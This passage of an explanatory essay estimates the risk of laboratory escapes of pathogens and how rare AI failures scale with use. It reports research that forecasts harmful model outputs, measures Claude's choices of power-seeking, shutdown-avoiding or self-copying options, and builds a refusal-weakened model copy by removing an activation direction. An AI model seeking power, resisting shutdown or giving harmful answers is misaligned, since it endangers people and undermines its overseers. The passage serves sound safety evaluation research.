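- The World Health Organization reported 43.
- A 2023 report by the Global BioLabs project, promoted by King's College London, found 69 in operation or under construction, in 27 countries.
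- Muluneh and colleagues identified 110, in 34 countries.

The number has probably grown since 2011, but estimates of the growth from these sources range from 13% to 190%. Counts can also differ within one country. Around 2008, the Federation of American Scientists reported 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, including some unconfirmed or unfinished ones, while the Government Accountability Office reported five.

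Counts of BSL-3 laboratories are larger and no more certain. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 in 149 countries, and 47% of the laboratories were in the United States. That implies about 1,660 American laboratories, up from 1,362 in 2008, though the two counts may not use the same definition.

If the number of working BSL-4 laboratories grew from 38 to 69, the yearly risk at each would have to fall by 45% to keep the expected number of accidents the same. Some of the 69 are still under construction, so the reduction needed today would be smaller.

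### Accidents that nobody reports

*Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023), a Chatham House research paper, found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents and that published reports greatly understate the problem. Manheim and Lewis describe reasons not to report an accident. Workers may expect blame even if they took every precaution, laboratories can lose funding, and governments may want to protect their reputations.

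Some infections also go unnoticed. A worker with a mild fever may never get tested, and an infection without symptoms may be found only through a blood test. Manheim and Lewis list three tuberculosis infections of this kind at a research company in Seattle.

Researchers who compare lists of accidents often find little overlap. A 2019 review of papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, included only three of the 71 incidents on Manheim and Lewis's list. The two reviews had different criteria, so nobody can use the overlap to calculate how many incidents both missed. But the small overlap suggests that a search of medical journals alone will miss most serious incidents.

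The select-agent programme's records have gaps too. Manheim and Lewis found that its reports omitted many incidents that a group called the Sunshine Project had uncovered for the same years through freedom-of-information requests. The reports also omitted several incidents that were already public. If only half of the infections in BSL-3 laboratories reached the programme, the yearly risk per laboratory would be 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

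A rough calculation suggests that the gap is wider in the rest of the world. At 0.2% a year, 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories would have about seven infections a year in total. Blacksell and colleagues found only about two a year with pathogens in risk groups 3 and 4, and some of those must have happened outside high-containment laboratories. Part of the difference may be because there were fewer such laboratories in the early 2000s, and because those outside the American programme may handle less dangerous pathogens. Even so, many infections are probably never published.

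### Is the rate falling?

The number of reported accidents depends on the true accident rate, the amount of work and the share of accidents that people report. If the true rate halves while the share reported doubles, the same amount of work produces the same number of reports. In most countries nobody measures either the amount of work or the share reported, so a change in the number of reports is weak evidence of a change in safety.

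Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues noticed a decline in reported incidents from 2021 but called it inconclusive because of the limits of reporting. Publication delays could produce the same pattern, since recent accidents have had less time to appear in journals. They also credit the select-agent programme with reducing accidents. That may be right, but a count of published cases can't establish it without a measure of exposure.

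Older reviews don't show a clear trend either. Harding and Byers found 143 *Brucella* infections and six SARS infections in reports from 1979 to 2004. When they extended their review to 2015, they added another 235 *Brucella* infections but no SARS infections. Manheim and Lewis call the overall direction ambiguous.

Canada is better placed to estimate how often accidents happen because its licensed laboratories must report incidents to a national system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, and officials can compare the number of reports with the number of licences. American officials can make a similar comparison for the select-agent programme because they know which laboratories and workers it covers. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues warn that underreporting and incomplete reports remain problems in both countries.

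Even with perfect reporting, a change in the infection rate would take a long time to detect. Suppose American BSL-3 select-agent laboratories can expect four infections every seven years. If nothing changed, they would still have a 24% chance of two or fewer infections in the next seven years, which might look like a halving of the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving at the usual 5% significance level, investigators would need about 80 years of data from before the change and another 80 from after it. Reports of releases, like those of other near misses, could reveal a change within about a year if people remained equally willing to report.

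### A disputed death in Irkutsk

A possible laboratory accident can go uncounted, as a death in Siberia showed in the autumn of 2026. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute, was hospitalized with severe pneumonia on 29 September and died on 2 October. That day, The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) attributed her death to plague, citing media reports and a regional leader. Some reports said she had caught it at the institute. The authorities put about 200 of her contacts under quarantine or observation.

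Russian health officials then said she had died of pneumonia of unknown cause. The regional governor called it community-acquired pneumonia and said she had been vaccinated and there had been no accident at the institute, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). The authorities reported that nearly 5,000 samples contained no dangerous pathogens and that her body contained no microorganisms linked to her work, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete* (2026).

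Shipilova may have worked with plague bacteria. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, found that a D.N. Shipilova from the institute had co-authored research on the bacteria published earlier that year. This makes an exposure at work possible, but it isn't evidence that one happened. Plague also occurs naturally in the region.

WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) reported no evidence of continuing transmission but called the lack of a confirmed diagnosis a key uncertainty. On 27 October, Young wrote in *Russia's plague lab mystery* (2026) that Russia still hadn't disclosed the cause of the pneumonia or explained the scale of its response.

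Reviewers will probably leave the case out unless a diagnosis emerges. Manheim and Lewis didn't count suspected but unconfirmed exposures, and Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues excluded reports that didn't name the pathogen. These rules are sensible, since counting every rumour would make the totals meaningless. But if Shipilova did catch plague at work, the omission would matter, because Blacksell and colleagues found only two laboratory-acquired plague infections in almost 22 years, both in the United States and both fatal.

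### The draft American biosafety policy

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has proposed changes that could improve American records of laboratory accidents. Its current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes replacing them with a policy for research on all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. An institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biohazard research, whoever funds it.

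NIH also asked for comments on a draft template for incident reports. A common form could make reports from different institutions easier to compare, especially if it separates exposures from infections and escapes. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

The policy wouldn't bind companies that take no NIH money, although NIH asked how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. It would also cover only research, which leaves out clinical laboratories, where Dhawan and colleagues found almost as many infections as in research laboratories.

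If the policy leads more laboratories to report, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise even if the work becomes safer. To tell whether a rise came from more reporting or from less safe work, NIH would need to collect the number of laboratories and the hours worked along with the incident reports.

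## How likely is an escape that starts a pandemic?

None of the eleven infections in the American select-agent records spread beyond the worker who caught it. The one possible case of a pandemic that began in a laboratory is the return of an old influenza strain in 1977. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) lists it among outbreaks of laboratory origin. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), the virologist Ron Fouchier objected that nobody knows what happened, and that researchers at the time were also testing influenza strains on people. Because there is at most one past case, researchers have to estimate the parts of the pandemic risk separately and combine them.

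### The chain of events

A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely among people and cause serious disease if it escaped. Around 2011, Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Natural H5N1 has killed about 60% of people known to have caught it, but rarely passes from person to person.

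The calculation uses the number of laboratories that do such work, the number of years they do it, the yearly risk p that a pathogen escapes from a given laboratory, and the chance s that an escape starts a pandemic.

total risk = 1 − (1 − p × s)^(laboratories × years)

The total is small. It is roughly the product of the four numbers, so if any one of them is ten times too high, the total will be about ten times too high.

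The chance s is below 100% because even a contagious virus often dies out. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others on average. If that number varies from person to person only as much as chance would produce, an escape through one infected worker has a 58% chance of taking hold. If most people infect nobody and a few infect many, so that the variance is ten times the mean, the chance falls to about 10%.

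### Ten laboratories for ten years

Klotz and Sylvester assumed that at least ten laboratories would take up this kind of research and continue it for ten years. For p they used 0.2% a year, from the same four American infections as Lipsitch and Inglesby. All four had gone undetected or unreported, which they treated as an escape because the worker would have gone home with the infection. The total risk of at least one escape is then:

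1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 = 18%

The rate is probably somewhat too low. All four infections happened at BSL-3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years used to calculate the rate also include select-agent laboratories at BSL-2 and BSL-4. Klotz and Sylvester asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, for the number of BSL-3 laboratories alone, but didn't get it.

The worst case assumes that each laboratory has a 2.4% risk of an escape per year, which gives a 91% chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years. Multiplying this by a 30% chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic gives a pandemic risk of 27%. The chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic ranges from 1% to 30%, depending on how contagious the virus is, how the worker commutes and whether the worker's contacts go into quarantine before they infect others. With a yearly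 escape risk of 0.2% and a 1% chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic, the ten-year pandemic risk is only 0.2%.

The 27% is also calculated as if all ten laboratories stopped work after the first escape. At 2.4% a year they would have 2.4 escapes on average, and if each has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, the total risk is 51%. Governments might well stop the research if they knew about an escape, but these are escapes that nobody has noticed or reported.

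### Where the 2.4% comes from

The higher rate comes from plans for a single building, the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, where the US government wanted to study diseases of livestock. The Department of Homeland Security published a risk assessment in 2010 and called the risk from the facility "extremely low". A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, disagreed. According to the National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the department hadn't added up the risk over all the ways the virus could get out and over the fifty years the facility would operate. Its own estimates implied a chance of nearly 70% that foot-and-mouth disease virus would escape and infect animals outside. Spread evenly over the fifty years, that is:

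1 − (1 − 0.70)^(1/50) = 2.4% a year

The foot-and-mouth assessment is a poor guide to influenza laboratories. The disease affects cattle, pigs and similar animals, and the two most likely escape routes in the assessment were contaminated objects and workers who hadn't worn respirators. Neither route requires anyone to fall ill. But Klotz and Sylvester's 30% is the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic, so their worst case multiplies it by the probability of a different kind of event, an escape that need not make anyone ill.

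By 2012, the department had revised its assessment. It now considered 142 events that could release the virus and put their combined risk at 0.11% over fifty years, or about one in 46,000 a year, which was about 1,100 times lower than its earlier estimate. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found the general methods much improved and accepted that a more complete building design might explain some of the drop, but it rejected the result.

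One reason was that the revised assessment used very low rates of human error without support from published research. In at least one case, it assumed that the facility's workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people elsewhere. It also treated all events as independent. The committee warned that several inputs might each be too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, and that such errors multiply. If three inputs were each ten times too low, the result would be a thousand times too low, which would account for nearly all of the difference between the two assessments.

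The committee thought, however, that the department had exaggerated the risks from earthquakes and tornadoes. The department had concluded that these were about twenty times more likely to release the virus than everyday operations. At that ratio, everyday accidents account for only about one in a million of the total yearly risk of one in 46,000. The committee found such low figures inconsistent with the record of other complex industrial systems.

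The committee gave no figure of its own. It had also criticised the first assessment, and said the true risk could be well above 70%. Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee because it had no stake in the facility. That is a fair reason to doubt the 0.11%, but it doesn't justify applying 2.4% to ten influenza laboratories. Their 18% case rests on much better evidence than their 91% case.

### Once in 33 billion years

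Fouchier thought that even 0.2% was far too high for his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. Staff there handle the viruses through gloves built into sealed cabinets, and they work in pairs when handling animals. They are vaccinated against H5N1, and after any possible exposure they take the antiviral drug oseltamivir and go into quarantine. Fouchier started from the select-agent records, in which none of the infections involved a virus, and then lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution. The table uses the higher end of his range.

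| Step | Factor | Yearly risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | | 1 in 70,000 per person |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | ÷ 10 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccine, 65% effective | × 0.35 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drug, 80% effective | × 0.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten people with access | × 10 | 1 in 1 million for the laboratory |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | × 0.6 | 1 in 1.7 million |
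| Vaccinated, treated workers give off less virus | ÷ 100 | 1 in 170 million |
| Quarantine leaves one contact at most, not 100 | ÷ 100 | 1 in 17 billion |
| The virus spreads less well than human influenza | ÷ 2 | 1 in 33 billion |

The 60% chance of spread is the top of a range from earlier studies. At the bottom of that range, 5%, the result is one such event in 400 billion years. Fouchier called the risk "negligible" and noted that the Earth is only about five billion years old. The precautions and the final adjustment together cut the risk by a factor of almost three million. Without them, the same starting figures, including the 60% chance of spread, give one such event in about 12,000 years.

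In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz pointed out that an infection "once in a million years" means a 63% chance of at least one within a million years, and that the more useful figure is the risk across all laboratories over the life of the research. With thirty laboratories as safe as Fouchier's, the chance of an infection within ten years is 0.03%. Klotz multiplied this by a 10% chance that an infection starts a pandemic and by 140 million deaths, to get 4,200 expected deaths. He had accepted Fouchier's estimate of the chance of infection but not his estimate of the chance of spread. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread, about 3 in 100,000, the calculation gives about one expected death, so most of their disagreement is about what happens after a worker is infected.

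### Do Fouchier's factors hold up?

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. He had first divided one by the number of laboratory-years to get an upper limit on the infection rate. By the rule of three, however, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15% a year, three times his limit. Many of those laboratories also worked with bacteria. If only a third of the laboratory-years involved viruses, the limit rises to 0.44%, so the record doesn't rule out a rate of 0.2%.

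They added that nothing shows virus laboratories to be safer than bacteria laboratories. The record contains a hint that they may be. If a third of the work involved viruses and was as risky as the rest, there would be a 20% chance that none of the four BSL-3 infections was viral, but only about a 1% chance that none of all eleven was. But nobody knows the true share, and viral infections have happened in high-containment laboratories in several other countries. This part of the dispute changes the answer by a factor of ten at most, which is small compared with three million.

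The tenfold reduction for better containment was an assumption. Lipsitch and Inglesby called it arbitrary, and Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, agreed that it needed more analysis. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, blamed human error for 67% of 128 incidents reported to the NIH and 79% of 749 reported to the select-agent programme. He doubted that better buildings could prevent such incidents. But a sealed cabinet can make some errors harmless, since a worker who drops a dish inside one doesn't breathe in its contents. Some reduction is plausible, but nobody has measured its size.

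Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that Fouchier had counted some of the protection from the vaccine and the drug twice. Many laboratories in the select-agent records already vaccinate their staff and treat them promptly after an exposure, so some of the recorded infections happened despite these measures. How much he double-counted depends on how many of the laboratories had an effective vaccine or drug for their pathogen. Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed out that nobody can be sure before an experiment that a vaccine will work against the strain the experiment produces. Fouchier conceded that vaccines weren't readily available for some kinds of bird flu, such as H7. Together, the adjustments for the vaccine and the drug lower his estimate by a factor of 14, so the estimated risk would still be tiny without them.

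The two factors of 100 matter far more. The first accounts for vaccinated and treated workers giving off less virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical studies that the drug makes people about five times less infectious and the vaccine perhaps 1.7 times, so the combined factor is between five and eight. The second factor, for quarantine, was not based on any data. Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure, and Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections.

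Unnoticed infections limit how much quarantine can reduce the risk. Merler and colleagues simulated the escape of an influenza virus in the Netherlands and found a 5 to 15% chance that nobody would detect it. Suppose quarantine cuts the chance of spread a hundredfold when someone notices the infection, but does nothing in the 5 to 15% of cases when nobody does. It would then cut the overall risk only 6- to 17-fold. Better quarantine rules would hardly improve on that, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from infections that nobody notices.

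The last and smallest factor is two. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compared 240 estimates and found that transmission between ferrets explains 66% of the variation in transmission between people across types of influenza. A virus that spreads less well between ferrets therefore probably spreads less well between people, as Fouchier assumed. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that this assumption conflicts with his argument that the strains were adapted to ferrets rather than people. If results in ferrets don't predict much about people, the experiments are less useful for recognising dangerous viruses in nature.

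The multiplication leaves out accidents in which staff send out a dangerous pathogen because they believe the sample is harmless. This happened with anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and bird flu in three incidents that the CDC disclosed in 2014. A US Defense Department laboratory made the same mistake with anthrax for twelve years and sent live bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories. Sealed cabinets and vaccines protect only the people who work where the pathogen is supposed to be. Fouchier correctly answered that the CDC incidents had infected nobody. But if a mistake of this kind infected someone elsewhere only once in 100,000 laboratory-years, and that infection had a 5% chance of spreading widely, each laboratory would have a one in two million chance per year of starting a widespread outbreak this way, however safe the laboratory itself was.

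A rough recalculation puts the yearly risk for one laboratory between one in 13,000 and one in 450,000, before allowing for samples sent out by mistake. It uses the 0.15% limit on infections and the original 5 to 60% chance of spread. It also assumes that the vaccine makes every infected worker 1.7 times less infectious, and that the drug and quarantine work as well as anyone has proposed, except in the 5 to 15% of cases that nobody notices. Lipsitch and Inglesby's original estimate was higher, between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*. Fouchier seems right that precautions like his can bring the risk below the average for BSL-3 laboratories, but his figure of 33 billion years depends on several guesses and on every precaution working each time.

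Fouchier also noted that nobody had caught influenza in a decade of transmission studies. By his account, just over a handful of laboratories had done such work with bird flu. Six laboratories working for ten years would make 60 laboratory-years. By the rule of three, 60 laboratory-years without an infection rule out only infection rates above about 5% per laboratory per year.

### Fourteen laboratories for five years

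Fouchier disputed Klotz's guess that 30 laboratories were involved. In a later manuscript, *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz searched the medical literature from 2012 to 2018 and found 14 institutions. His criteria were broader than Fouchier's, since they included human influenza strains from past pandemics to which few people are still immune, but his search would have missed unpublished work and some papers in Chinese.

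Klotz also used a longer record, covering about 4,067 institution-years of the select-agent programme from 2003 to 2017, in which he counted ten undetected or unreported infections. That gives a yearly escape risk of 0.246% per institution and a total risk of 15.8% for 14 institutions over five years. However, the ten infections came from only seven reported releases, one of which infected three workers. If those seven releases are the independent events, the yearly risk is 0.17% and the total is 11%. Klotz's own higher estimate, which adds four unclear cases to the ten, is 21%.

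In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) quote Klotz's yearly rate as 0.3% and his total as 15.8%, but a yearly rate of 0.3% at each of 14 laboratories gives 19% over five years. The 15.8% follows from Klotz's own rate of 0.246%.

Klotz used NIH records to estimate much higher rates, between 1.6% and 2.8% a year, and a five-year total of 68% to 87%. These figures are probably too high, because he could count only the 58 institutions that had reported at least one incident, and because four of the thirteen infections were latent tuberculosis, which isn't contagious unless it becomes active.

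Klotz used 15% as the chance that an escape starts a pandemic, from a range of 5 to 40%. This is the weakest number in his calculation. He treated Merler and colleagues' 5 to 15% as the chance of a pandemic, although his 2014 paper with Sylvester had quoted it as the chance that an escape goes undetected. Multiplying the 15.8% chance of an escape over five years by 15% gives a pandemic risk of 2.4% (Klotz prints 2.5%). The ends of his range give 0.8% and 6.3%.

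The consultancy Gryphon Scientific made a separate, more detailed estimate for the US government. It put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind causes a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The paper assumes that a quarter of this research takes place in the United States, which would put the worldwide risk from accidents at 0.04% to 2% over five years. Klotz's estimate is slightly above the top of this range.

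Fouchier argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, because natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every thirty years. That rate implies a 15% chance of one in any five years, about six times Klotz's figure for laboratories. Nature does seem the greater danger. But if Klotz's figures are right, the difference is smaller than the "orders of magnitude" Fouchier claimed, and the laboratory risk adds to the natural one.

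### Regular testing of laboratory staff

If most of the danger comes from infections that nobody notices, testing staff who feel well should reduce it. High-containment laboratories don't do this routinely. Cohen and colleagues simulated the effect of such testing with a model of 20 laboratory workers and 980 people in the surrounding community. Each 100-day simulation began with one worker infected with a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, which people can pass on before they have symptoms. The table gives the share of simulations in which at least 50 people became infected.

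| Tests per worker per week | Test detects 50% of infections at best, isolation after two days | Test detects 80% at best, isolation after one day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 24% | 16% |
| Five | 19% | 12% |

In the model, testing frequency mattered more than test sensitivity. If influenza responded in the same way, weekly testing would lower Klotz's estimate of the five-year pandemic risk from 2.4% to between 1.1% and 1.7%. Even five tests a week and quick isolation made a large outbreak only 3.5 times less likely, compared with the hundredfold reduction that Fouchier expected from quarantine. The comparison is inexact because his staff would quarantine after a known exposure, while the simulated workers isolated only after a positive test or, in some cases, symptoms. The model also left out vaccines and drugs.

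An outbreak of 50 people isn't a pandemic, and only 32% of the simulated outbreaks of that size were still growing near the end of the 100 days. In a community of 1,000, though, an outbreak can also stop because it runs out of people to infect. The model begins with an infected worker, so it can't estimate how often workers become infected. Cohen and colleagues say earlier research hasn't established that rate well.

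The model also assumes that tests never give a false alarm. Testing twenty workers weekly takes 1,040 tests a year. If one test in a thousand is wrongly positive, the laboratory will have about one false alarm a year. At Klotz's rate, it would have a real undetected infection about once in 400 years, so a positive result would almost always be false. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend a second test before a long isolation. Keeping one worker at home for a few days because of a false alarm still seems reasonable if the pathogen could start a pandemic.

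### Does AI widen the pool?

All these estimates assume a fixed number of laboratories. AI could raise that number by helping more people do work that now requires years of training, and the newcomers might also have more accidents. Suppose another 14 laboratories joined Klotz's 14, each with ten times the yearly escape risk of an original laboratory. The chance of at least one escape in five years would rise from 16% to 85%.

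In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models had become as good as top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates give total risks of 3% and 14%. These estimates cover both attacks and accidents, without a separate rate for accidents, and the survey was mainly about AI helping people to cause harm deliberately.

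In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some evidence that those models had not yet made such work accessible to beginners, but newer models are considerably more capable.

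The trial measured ability, which matters more for misuse than for accidents, because making a weapon requires finishing the work, while an accident can happen at any step. A beginner whom AI encourages to try could be infected even if the attempt fails. To estimate that risk, researchers would have to count the spills, needle injuries and exposures among people working with and without AI, and how many more people take up the work because of AI.

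## How do rare AI failures grow with the number of uses?

AI services accumulate opportunities for failure much faster than laboratories do. Fourteen influenza laboratories working for five years accumulate only 70 laboratory-years. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second. If a model fails on average once in a billion queries and answers a billion queries a day, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day and a 99.9% chance within a week. At ChatGPT's volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

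### What a few thousand test queries miss

Developers usually evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries. At a failure rate of one in a billion, 5,000 queries have a one in 200,000 chance of revealing a failure. By the rule of three, 5,000 queries without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.06%, which would mean 1.5 million failures a day at ChatGPT's volume.

An average failure rate also hides large differences between queries. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. Asking each query only once isn't enough to tell whether that probability is zero or 0.1%.

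*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

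An automated judge classified the answers, and its mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would show at least one "harmful" answer. The judge seems to have done better than that, because even if every answer it flagged from Olmo was a false alarm, its error rate on that model was about one in 50,000.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

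Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one.
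3. Take the ten highest values and fit a straight line to them on a suitable scale.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The third step comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of curves, whatever the ordinary values look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

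ψ = −ln(−ln p)

In a Gumbel tail, the share of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line with a negative slope a:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

For the top one query in n, the share is 1/n. Solving for the score and converting it back gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints ln n − b in the first of these formulas, which is a slip, since the line before it implies a plus sign.)

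The argument for a Gumbel curve is partly an analogy. Language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, and Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is a similar kind of search. This is a reason to try the curve, but tests are needed to show whether it fits.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

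| Top one query in | Elicitation probability of at least | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 45% | forecast |

The two measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

If the whole tail follows this line, the average elicitation probability is about one in 750,000. Most of that average comes from queries too rare to appear in the test, so averaging the 1,000 test queries directly would typically give only about one in six million. Over 100,000 queries, each answered once, the total risk is about 12%, although even the worst query will probably have an elicitation probability of only a few percent. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that total risk, which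 they call aggregate risk, could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments concerned dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers calculated how likely two Claude models and their untuned base versions were to respond to each query with one specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, a set 10 to 900 times as large.

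For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set threshold, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
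| Total risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned actions | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The log-normal fit did worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the failures come from extreme ones. It also underestimated the highest elicitation probability, the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for dangerous information, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses concerned tiny probabilities, where even a large relative error may not matter much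 in practice.

The last row of the table comes from a different experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions. One option in each question involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer gives a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option had an average error of 0.05 with the Gumbel method and 0.12 with the log-normal fit. The Gumbel method's advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18, when no test prompt had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

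In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information, instead of calculating the probability of one exact sentence. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any query would produce this information were off by an average factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest value in the test. But these forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries.

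Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation", which seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, over a thousand times further than any they tested, and the line would have to stay straight over that whole range. Suppose one query in ten million belongs to a rare type that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of including such a query, and results from the other queries might not reveal that the type exists. At ChatGPT's volume, it would still cause 250 failures a day.

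### Estimating very small probabilities

These forecasts also depend on accurate elicitation probabilities. The probability of one exact sentence is quick to calculate, but a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. Sampling counts the content however it is worded, but if a failure happens once in 100,000 answers, it takes about a million answers to see ten examples. In 2026, several groups published methods that need less computation.

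Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. To make the copy, they find the direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it so that the copy refuses less often. They then use importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

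On the five open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. It also worked for estimating how often models responded to harmless questions with flattery or invented facts. The researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, so they couldn't verify estimates far below one in 10,000, such as one of five in a trillion.

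Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the copy fails in different ways from the original. If 99% of the original's failures are of a kind that the copy almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about 100 times too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. The estimate could also be about 100 times too high if the true failure rate is one in a million but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

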